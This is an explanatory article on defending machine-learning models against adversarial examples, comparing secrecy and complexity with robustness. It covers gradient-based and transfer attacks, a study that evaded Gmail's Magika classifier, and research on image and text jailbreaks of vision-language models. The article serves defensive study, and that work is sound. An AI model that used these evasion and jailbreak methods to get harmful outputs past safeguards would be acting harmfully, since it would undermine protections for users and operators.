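# System complexity versus robustness as defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning

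## Adversarial attacks and the two ways of resisting them

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is an attempt to make the model err by altering its input, such as a photograph, recording, email or program file, without changing the model itself. An altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. The alteration is usually slight, and in a picture it may be invisible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US standards agency NIST, lists demonstrations against spam filters from as early as 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) later showed that hardly perceptible changes could mislead deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition.

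Some defenders against adversarial attacks make the deployed system different from any system the attacker can practise on, by keeping it secret, adding randomness or building it from many parts. Others make the model itself hard to fool, even for an attacker who has a full copy of it. Critics of secrecy and complexity argue that they are fragile defences because they depend on what the attacker has not yet found out.

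### A small change in the right direction

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) correctly labels the list x as "panda". The attacker adds a list of small changes, η, and submits x + η instead. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses a panda to illustrate how two pictures can look identical to people and still receive different labels. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under one common convention, no single number may change by more than ε (‖η‖∞ ≤ ε). Other conventions limit the overall length of η or the number of pixels it changes.

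In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 0.007, which was enough to change the answer given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

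What made so small a change effective was its direction. The input gradient of a model gives the direction and rate at which the model's error grows as the input changes, and Goodfellow and colleagues computed the perturbation from it in a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error, θ is its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and y is the correct label. The formula moves every number in the picture by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction would increase the error. In a simple linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, this shifts the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the count of input numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has about 150,000 numbers. If m is 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration) and ε is 0.007, each change adds only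 0.00007 to the score on average, but all of them together add about 10.5.

Random noise of the same size does far less, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The attacker therefore needs the right direction, and the exact direction depends on θ. Defences that work by hiding information from the attacker rely on this dependence.

Any statement about how well an attack works also has to include the budget. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is large, but people can still read the digits. The attack raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a more elaborate neural network to 89.4%.

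### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute the input gradient directly. Vassilev and colleagues also class adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. They call these assumptions very strong and explain that researchers make them to test a system against the worst case.

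An attacker without the target model's parameters may still be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. A query attack uses those outputs to improve an adversarial example step by step. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is few enough to be practical but still gives the target's operator a chance to detect and limit them.

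A transfer attack requires neither the target model's parameters nor repeated queries to it. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model for the same task, carries out a white-box attack on the surrogate, and submits the resulting adversarial example to the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that one perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. In later digit-recognition experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with direct access to it and 40.9% of those made on a differently trained network.

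Vassilev and colleagues call intermediate cases gray-box. For example, an attacker might know the network's architecture (its layout) but not its parameters, or might have data much like the training data.

Transfer attacks are a particular problem for deployed systems. A company that offers a model over the internet normally keeps the parameters on its own servers, and it can limit the number of queries, charge for them or block a customer who sends hundreds of near-identical pictures. A transfer attack avoids all these protections because the attacker does the work on their own machine and may send the target only one input. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it to the real one.

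It is less clear how often criminals go to such trouble. The same survey describes a commercial phishing page detector that combines several models and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 doubtful samples, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, in which users relied on masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Most of the evidence on transfer attacks comes from researchers, and it tells us more about what a capable attacker could do than about what the average one does.

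### Two strategies of defence

Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to check every photo sellers upload, to keep weapons off the site. An attacker wants to list a gun and has downloaded a public image classifier to practise on.

The marketplace can try to make its filter hard to copy, predict or work out, an approach called security through complexity, in four ways. First, it can make its classifier privately different by training on its own photographs, choosing an unusual architecture, or scrambling every picture according to a secret key, which is a small random value. A perturbation tuned to the public classifier may then push the private one in a direction that does not help the attacker. Second, it can add randomness at prediction time, for example by resizing each upload by a random amount, so that the attacker cannot know exactly what the classifier will receive. Third,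 it can run several models, called an ensemble, and either combine their outputs or pick one at random for each upload. Fourth, it can make the classifier one of many components, alongside a check of the listing's text, a look at the seller's history and a human reviewer. Getting the photograph past the classifier is then only a component-level success, while the attacker wants system-level success, which means getting the gun listed for sale.

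Adding components to a system can also give attackers more ways in. Schneier (2020) points out in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that every machine learning system also contains ordinary software, and expects most attackers to target that software. Someone who breaks into the database and swaps the labels "gun" and "turtle" does not need an adversarial perturbation. A component that blocks one attack may therefore expose the system to another, so the number of components is a poor guide to how safe a system is.

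The other strategy is robustness. A model f is robust at an input x if it gives the correct label y for every permitted change:

f(x + η) = y for all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε

This condition does not depend on what the attacker knows. If no perturbation within the budget works, even a full copy of the model will not help anyone find one. Since nobody can try every perturbation, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A stronger attack can lower this figure, so unless a mathematical proof backs it, it is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbations within the budget. Vassilev and colleagues name three methods that have remained effective: adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, and two that yield proofs, randomized smoothing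 and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy or require more computation. They also protect only against perturbations within the budget, and a budget of invisible pixel changes does not include disguises such as the wig worn by a man who got false driver's licences past ID.me.

A defence that uses randomness can belong to either strategy. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random noise, counts as robustness because its guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows about the noise. Resizing images at random counts as complexity if it helps only against attackers who don't account for it.

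### Secret designs and secret keys

Cryptographers had this argument much earlier. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the second in English as the requirement that the system "must not require secrecy" and "can be stolen by the enemy without ...". Petitcolas states the modern form more strictly, saying that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

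Kerckhoffs already distinguished a system's design from its key in *La cryptographie militaire*. He explained that by secrecy he meant the material part of the system, such as its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not the key. Too many people had to carry this material, and the enemy could capture a set in any engagement. Correspondents could memorise a key and, under his third requirement, change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget the requirement that keys be replaceable.

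Kerckhoffs also rejected the argument that a cipher only needs to hold for a short time. Some authorities held that wartime orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resisted for that long would do, especially if the army could change keys. Kerckhoffs replied that reports from a besieged town stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message under the same key. He considered changing keys essential in principle but warned against counting on it in the confusion of a long campaign.

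In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon adopted the principle as a working assumption, writing in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that "the enemy knows the system being used", a phrase now known as Shannon's maxim. He expected the objection that real enemies often do not know the system, and gave two replies. First, an analyst who is unsure which of three types of cipher he faces can treat the type as part of the key. If the three are equally likely, this adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of uncertainty, while a key of twenty random letters adds about 94. By this measure, a secret design adds only as much uncertainty as a very short key. Second, the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because one must expect the enemy to discover the system.

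Machine learning fits this scheme imperfectly. The parameters of a deployed model are secret, as a key is, but there may be billions of them and the owner cannot replace them without retraining, so in that respect they resemble Kerckhoffs's code dictionary. Retraining may not help much either, because an attack built for one model often works on another, whereas the wrong key to a good cipher yields nonsense. However many possible values a secret key has, it protects a model only to the extent that attacks built for one value fail on the others.

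Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply lessons from computer security to AI. They accept that the idea that hiding a design helps to protect it is "in a technical sense correct", because a defender who builds in the best available measures and then discloses nothing forces attackers to spend effort working out the system first. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security and, over time, tends to weaken the design, as fewer outsiders examine it and report flaws. The longer version of the paper adds that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack someone found, so hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw in place for others to find.

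They write about transparency, not adversarial attacks, and do not measure either strategy. They also note that many AI systems optimise a metric that only stands in for the real goal, and that publishing the metric makes it easier to game. This favours concealment in AI, and they see no good analogue for the problem in computer security. The cryptographic tradition gives good reason to distrust a defence that depends on a secret design, but no way to estimate how well such a defence would work against a particular attacker.

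Experiments can test how far each form of complexity lowers the attack success rate, against which attackers, and for how long. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated aim. An experimenter can measure it with and without the defence, at the same perturbation budget, for an attacker who has only a surrogate, then for one who can also send queries, and then for one who knows the design and lacks only the key. Suppose a defence cuts success from 80% to 20% against the attacker with only a surrogate, but success rises to 75% once the attacker has read a description of the design. Nearly all of the protection would then have come from the attacker not knowing the design, and it would last about as long as the design stayed secret.

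## Why an attack built on one model works on another

For small perturbations, the damage a transfer attack will do can be predicted from how steeply the target's error rises as the input changes and how closely the surrogate's input gradient aligns with the target's. Security through complexity mostly affects how well the gradients align, while robustness affects how steeply the error rises.

### The transfer formula

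Let g be the target's input gradient at a picture x, and ĝ the surrogate's. Researchers usually call the model's error, J, its loss. Over short distances the loss changes almost in a straight line, so a perturbation η raises the target's loss by about

ΔJ ≈ η · g

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the budget ε limits the overall length of η (an L2 budget). An attacker who knows only the surrogate does best, as far as they can tell, by moving the full distance along the surrogate's gradient, so that η = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

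ΔJ ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) = ε × S × R

S is the size of the target's input gradient. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A white-box attacker uses g itself, so R is 1 and the loss rises by ε × S. R is therefore the fraction of that increase that a transferred attack achieves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and noted that similar results hold for other kinds of budget.

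Suppose the perturbation size ε is 0.1, the gradient size S is 10 and the alignment R is 0.5. One defender lowers R to 0.1 by making the model unusual, and another lowers S to 1 by making the model robust.

| Target | Gradient size S | Alignment R | Rise in loss, transfer attack | Rise in loss, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unusual | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
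| Robust | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Both defences work against this surrogate. But an attacker who finds a better surrogate for the unusual model, or steals the model itself, can do up to ten times as much damage to it. Even an attack built on a perfect copy of the robust model raises that model's loss by only 0.1.

The formula has two limits. A rise in loss changes the label only if the picture crosses the boundary between two categories, and some pictures start further from that boundary than others. The straight-line approximation can also fail, because the gradient may be tiny at x while the loss climbs steeply a short distance away. Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* gives an extreme case. If a classifier returns only a label, such as "airplane", and no probabilities, a minute change to the picture doesn't change the output, so there is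 no gradient to follow. But the classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before, and a transfer attack from a smooth surrogate will often find such pictures. Goodfellow and Papernot call this failed defence gradient masking. A small S counts as robustness only if the loss stays flat for every change within the budget.

### Complex targets and simple surrogates

Demontis and colleagues use "complexity" in a narrower sense than in the phrase "security through complexity". They mean a model's capacity to fit its training data, which designers control through settings such as regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's function smooth. They compare complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. Gradient sizes also do not compare well across algorithms. In their tests, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

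A more complex target is usually easier to attack because it tends to have larger input gradients, but attacks built on a more complex surrogate tend to transfer less well. To explain why, Demontis and colleagues define a third quantity, V, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of the same kind of data. If V is large, the surrogate's loss has peaks that come from chance features of its training set, and an attacker who climbs one may find an input that fools only the surrogate.

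They tested this on handwritten eights and nines, training each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, without sending the target any queries. They trained a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each of six learning algorithms, including neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). In every algorithm except random forests, which have no gradient, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Attacks built on simpler surrogates also transferred better on average, and training those surrogates on only a fifth of the data made little difference. The alignment between two models, measured on unmodified digits, correlated with the share of white-box damage that carried over.

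A second test used DREBIN, a collection of about 125,000 Android apps, some 5,000 of them malicious. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, so that the app would keep working. The main findings held, except that random forests were much more robust than they had been on digits. They had been easy to fool on digits because the attack altered nearly every pixel, and some trees changed their output when a single pixel rose above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack on apps changed only a few features, so it seldom affected every tree.

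A marketplace that replaces a simple photo filter with a larger, less regularised one to be different may therefore change both the alignment and the gradient size. If the alignment halves while the gradient size doubles, the transfer attack does as much damage as before and the white-box attack does twice as much. Demontis and colleagues advise defenders to prefer simpler, more strongly regularised models, provided they still do their job well.

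### Why the gradients point the same way

In a space with 150,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. If the gradients of two separately trained networks align noticeably better than that, the alignment must have a cause.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that attacks transfer between models because of features in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that computes a number from an input x. When the two categories are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each input. Some useful features are not robust, because a tiny change to the input can reverse them even though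 they normally predict the label well. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these non-robust features along with robust ones such as the shape of an ear or a tail. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both networks.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The researchers perturbed each training picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to another category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that people would still call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It reached 63.3% accuracy, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing,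 so the perturbations must have contained real information about the categories used as new labels.

Leakage of faint traces of visible, robust features into the perturbations is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small amount of it. In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each category a fixed wrong label, so that a network relying on the visible content of the pictures would learn the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures. They then trained five architectures on pictures made this way with ResNet-50, a standard image network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

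If this account is right, training a model privately on one's own photographs gives limited protection, because other photographs of the same kind share the same fragile features. But the account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer between models and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

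In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many perpendicular directions of attack work on both of two models. The number of mutually perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient is at most 1/α², rounded down. If an attacker can succeed with 15% of the white-box damage (α = 0.15), there may be 44 such directions to choose from. On handwritten digits, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second one. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The overlap was much smaller between two convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images. About 15 directions fooled the first network, and about 2 of these also fooled the second. Even so,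 random mixtures fooled the second network 63% of the time.

They also measured where the boundaries between categories lie. In an adversarial direction, the first model's boundary was an average of 1.64 from a digit, and the second model's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. When the second model had gone through an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63. An attacker allowed to change a digit by up to 5 could still cross both boundaries.

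Sometimes an attacker needs only examples of the data, not a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged pictures of threes and pictures of sevens, then shifted each test digit along the difference between the two averages. People could still read the digits, but a linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% and a neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

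### A case where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also show that adversarial examples do not always transfer. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell threes from sevens. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every picture. In a three, one pixel had a positive value and the other a negative one, while in a seven both had the same sign. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. The quadratic model can multiply the two values and get the right answer every time.

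After retraining, small perturbations could still fool both models. Ordinary gradient attacks worked on the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels worked on the quadratic model. Neither attack worked on the other model, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

A defender can therefore block transfer without making the model robust, if the model relies on information that the attacker's surrogates ignore. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. The protection would also be narrow. They expect that adversarial examples built on a surrogate trained on all the input features would still transfer to models trained on separate subsets of those features. They also point out that an attacker who can extract a close copy of the target can attack any model that is weak in the white-box setting.

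### Averaging several surrogates

Attackers often build one adversarial example against several surrogates at once. A simplified calculation shows why this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose each model's input gradient is u + n, where u is a unit vector shared by all the models and n is noise, independent for each model, with an average squared length (variance) of s. In many dimensions, each model's noise is nearly perpendicular to u and to every other model's noise.

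Averaging the gradients of K surrogates leaves u as it was and shrinks the variance of the noise to s/K. The average then has a length of about √(1 + s/K), the target's gradient has a length of √(1 + s), and their product is about 1, because only the shared part matches. The alignment is therefore

R ≈ 1 / √((1 + s)(1 + s/K))

With s = 4, one surrogate gives an alignment of 0.20, three give 0.29 and ten give 0.38. Adding more surrogates can't raise the alignment above 1/√5, or about 0.45, because none of them contains the target's private noise.

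A defender can lower that ceiling by making the target noisier, but this doesn't weaken the transfer attack, because extra noise also makes the target's gradient longer. The rise in loss is ε times the alignment times the gradient size √(1 + s), which comes to ε/√(1 + s/K). The target's own noise has cancelled out, so the remaining s describes only the surrogates. With ε = 0.1 and ten surrogates with s = 4, increasing the target's noise from 4 to 24 lowers the alignment from 0.38 to 0.17, but the transfer attack still raises the loss by 0.085. The damage from a white-box attack grows from 0.22 to 0.5. In this model, differing from the surrogates protects the target only if it relies less on the shared direction u, as the quadratic model did when it switched to the two central pixels.

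Real surrogates are not independent in this way. If they all come from the same family of architectures, they probably share quirks that the target lacks, and averaging will not remove those. An attacker may do better with one well-chosen surrogate. Demontis and colleagues suggest using a single, strongly regularised surrogate to get a similar effect with less computation.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured the noise by comparing a network's gradient at a picture with its gradients at copies that differed by tiny random amounts. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for an adversarially trained one. They then tested a common trick in which the attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture at every step, which in effect averages the gradient over many versions of it. The trick raised the success rate of attacks on four other architectures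 from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was the standard network, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was the adversarially trained one. They suggest, but have not established, that averaging helps where there is noise to remove, while resizing shifts every gradient somewhat away from the right direction.

Attacks can transfer better when the surrogate, the model they are built on, has been adversarially trained. In a controlled comparison, Jiang and Chen kept the surrogate's architecture and training method fixed, varied only the perturbation budget used in adversarial training, and attacked Swin-B, which has a different architecture. The attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time from the standard surrogate, 88.4% from one trained with a budget of 0.5/255, and 44.4% from one trained with 8/255. Earlier work that they cite attributes the peak to a trade-off in which more robust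 training makes a surrogate smoother but eventually makes its gradients less like those of ordinary models. A defender who tests only against attacks from standard surrogates may therefore badly underestimate the danger, since slightly robust ones are available for download.

### What current attacks achieve

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions, using 1,000 pictures and allowing each colour value to change by up to 16/255. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless an attack required something else. The targets included VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT and Swin, from the newer family of vision transformers.

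| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Ten smaller steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

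The figures are attack success rates, which count every misclassification, including those the target would have made without an attack. Taking ten steps instead of one slightly more than doubled success on ResNet-50 but reduced it on all the other models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, reduces the problem. OPS, which computes gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the picture, had the highest average success rate in the benchmark, 91.2% across all thirteen models.

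A defender who tested ViT only against the ten-step attack would conclude that its unusual architecture stops more than 92% of attempts. Against OPS, with the same surrogate and budget, ViT stops fewer than 10%. The adversarially trained model also did worse against OPS, but its error rate rose by only 21 percentage points.

Using more surrogates helped too. When Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional networks together, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin. The best ensemble method reached 53.7% against ViT, well short of what OPS achieved from one network, so the way an attacker uses a surrogate can matter more than the number of surrogates.

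Transfer is much weaker when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In the targeted tests, OPS scored 13.0% on ViT, and the best method, L2T, scored 41.5%. The seller who wants to list a gun has an easier task, since any label the marketplace permits would work.

Wang and colleagues also found that the inventors of several newer attacks had not compared them with older attacks that worked at least as well. A claim that a defence stops "transfer attacks" therefore means little unless the researchers say which ones.

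### Image attacks on vision-language models

The clearest evidence against easy transfer comes from vision-language models, which take a picture and some text and write a reply. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to build image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make such models give useful answers to harmful requests. They used more than 40 open models and adjusted each picture using the gradient.

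Every picture worked on the model it was built for, usually within 500 steps, but almost none worked on any other model, even when the two models shared the same vision component or the same language component. A picture built against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. This is a worse result for the attacker than the toy model of averaging would predict.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When models had identical starting parameters and overlapping training data, the score for harmful and helpful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model under direct attack. An image built to attack a model after its first pass through the training data had lost most of its effect by the third pass. Using eight models very similar to the target, the researchers achieved nearly the maximum score,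 except against one model trained in a different sequence of stages. A serious effort mostly failed to find transferable image attacks, but the researchers stress that they do not claim such attacks are impossible. The models' language components were also small by current standards, at roughly 2 to 13 billion parameters.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on two networks that give identical answers to every input but store their intermediate results differently, as if one had rotated the other's internal coordinates. An attack on the input transfers perfectly because the networks compute the same function, but an attack that alters the intermediate results directly transfers only to the extent that the two sets of coordinates line up. The share of the damage that carries over is again a cosine, between the direction that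 matters in one network and its rotated version. If the rotation is random and the representation has H dimensions, this cosine averages zero and is typically about 1/√H in size. For H = 4,096, an illustrative figure, that is less than 2%.

In a test on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, perturbations of the picture transferred between models with little or no loss of effectiveness. Perturbations of the internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the networks have had the least opportunity to diverge.

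Applying this to vision-language models takes a further step, because a picture is an ordinary input to the whole system, as it is to a classifier. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the natural input to the language component, and that a picture, which reaches that component through a learned adapter, acts more like a direct change to its internal state. This is partly an analogy, but it fits the earlier failures. Gupta and colleagues also got image attacks to transfer between models whose representations were similar enough after the adapter.

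It also implies that text attacks should transfer between the same models, and they did. Gupta and colleagues optimised strings of text against two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across its targets, and tended to be higher on models built on the same language component. A model that resists image attacks built on other models may therefore still be vulnerable to text attacks.

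## Keeping the deployed model different or secret

If a company publishes a model and also runs it in its own product, attackers don't need to find a surrogate. For example, Google released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, as open source, and Gmail used it with the same parameters to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this model and then measured how well a series of private changes to the deployed copy would protect it.

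### Magika's role in Gmail

Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them. It first looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, classifiers including Magika identify the file's type and send it to a scanner for that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. An attacker who makes Magika mistake one type for another can therefore send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 from each of the beginning, middle and end, and chooses among 113 types. Its developers never presented it as robust, and they invited researchers to attack it.

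Nasr and colleagues measured the perturbation budget in bytes changed. Their first test used 1,130 files, ten of each type, and did not require altered files to still open. Changing five bytes was enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. When they required files to keep their format and function, changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases across seven common formats, and with larger changes the attack eventually succeeded on every type. With the Gmail team's permission, they sent an altered malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This was a single demonstration, and the file had to pass other checks as well as Magika.

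The byte count restricts an attacker less than a limit on changes to a picture, where a large change would be visible. Nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, so an attacker who needs to change 50 bytes instead of 13 can often do so. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### Private versions of the same model

When testing defences, Nasr and colleagues assumed that Google would keep the deployed model's parameters secret. The attacker still had the public model, its architecture and training code, and could train surrogate models on similar data. The researchers gathered about 20 million files to train these surrogates.

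The easiest private change is to retrain the same network from a different random starting point. With ten bytes changed, attacks built on one such copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a white-box attack. But the protection shrank quickly when the attacker trained more copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them. One extra copy helped the attacker noticeably, and with many copies the attack came close to the white-box result, because the copies' individual differences average out.

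Changing the architecture gave more protection against an attacker with a single surrogate. The attacker then trained surrogates that varied in depth, filter size and number of layers, and success rose as the surrogates became more numerous and diverse. Nasr and colleagues note that this does not guarantee evasion against a defender with a lot of computing power. All the surrogates kept Magika's general design, so it is unclear how well they would have worked against a radically different target.

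A third option is to change which bytes the model reads. The private model still took 1,536 bytes, but it started each of the three segments at a secret offset. This sharply reduced the transfer of attacks from a single surrogate. The attacker then trained surrogates with randomly chosen offsets, up to 4,096 of them, and the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could also submit test files narrowed down the offsets from the target's outputs, and so needed less computation.

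The number of possible secrets was a poor guide to how hard the attack would be. If each of the three offsets could take, say, 600 values, there would be 216 million combinations, and 4,096 surrogates would cover about 0.002% of them. But the attacker did not have to find the right combination, presumably because two models that read mostly the same bytes share most of their weaknesses.

Nasr and colleagues also tried adversarial training as a baseline. They trained a private model on ordinary files and on adversarial files in which they had changed up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. The model became more robust to small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit nearly always succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% with a limit of 10 bytes and to below 90% with a limit of 15. A loss of two percentage points is serious for a service that handles as many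 files as Gmail, and they did not pursue the method further.

However, this was a limited test of robustness. Adversarial training normally attacks the model being trained, so that it learns from its own current weaknesses. Here the adversarial files came from attacks on the public model, so the private model was mainly learning to resist attacks made with that one surrogate. Its failure beyond the training budget is also weaker evidence against robustness than it seems, since robustness covers only changes within the budget.

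### Making the public model a poor surrogate

A defender can also alter the public model without changing the private one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, developed this method for companies that run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version on customers' phones. They tested 19 pairs of models. Attacks built on the small model transferred to the large one with up to 100% success, and attackers who queried the large model needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries when they also used the small one.

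Their defence, which they call similarity unpairing, trains the public model to stay accurate while its input gradients turn away from those of the private model. In the version that worked best, training minimises

classification error + λ × R

where R is the gradient alignment between the two models and λ sets how much weight it gets. The alignment was a good predictor of attack success in their experiments, so they made it something that training could reduce directly.

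On CIFAR-10's small images, this worked very well with λ = 1. The share of white-box damage that a ten-step transfer attack achieved fell from 100% to 9%. The success rate of query attacks guided by the public model fell from 100% to 15%, and the average number of queries they needed rose from 29 to about 3,400. The public model lost only one percentage point of accuracy. With λ = 10, however, accuracy fell to 72% and the transferred share of the damage rose back to 86%, so the method needs careful tuning.

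Unpairing was much weaker on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories. Hong and colleagues compressed a model to 8-bit numbers for use on a phone and then unpaired it. The transferred share of the damage fell only from 100% to 91%, and query attacks still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed 240 queries instead of 13. After further analysis, they suggested that longer or more aggressive training might do better.

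The aim was to publish a second model without making the private one easier to attack, not to make the private model robust. The added vulnerability is the attacker's chance of success with the public model minus the chance without it. A company could reduce this to zero by training the public model separately, with different data and a different architecture, because an attacker could have trained such a model without the company's help. But the company would have to maintain two training programmes, and the small public model would usually be less accurate than one derived from the large private model.

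They also adversarially trained the server model before compressing it for phones. Attacks built on the compressed copies still did 80% to 100% as much damage as white-box attacks, as the transfer formula predicts for such close copies. Query attacks that used these copies succeeded 53% to 64% of the time. The robust models were 10% to 20% less accurate than undefended ones.

When Nasr and colleagues applied unpairing to Magika, the public model kept its accuracy and became a worse surrogate. But the attacker in their test knew about the method and used it to produce more versions of the public model. As the number of versions grew, the attacker needed to change far fewer bytes to reach 90% success. Unpairing changes only the model the defender releases, so it doesn't prevent the attacker from training others.

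### One round of encryption

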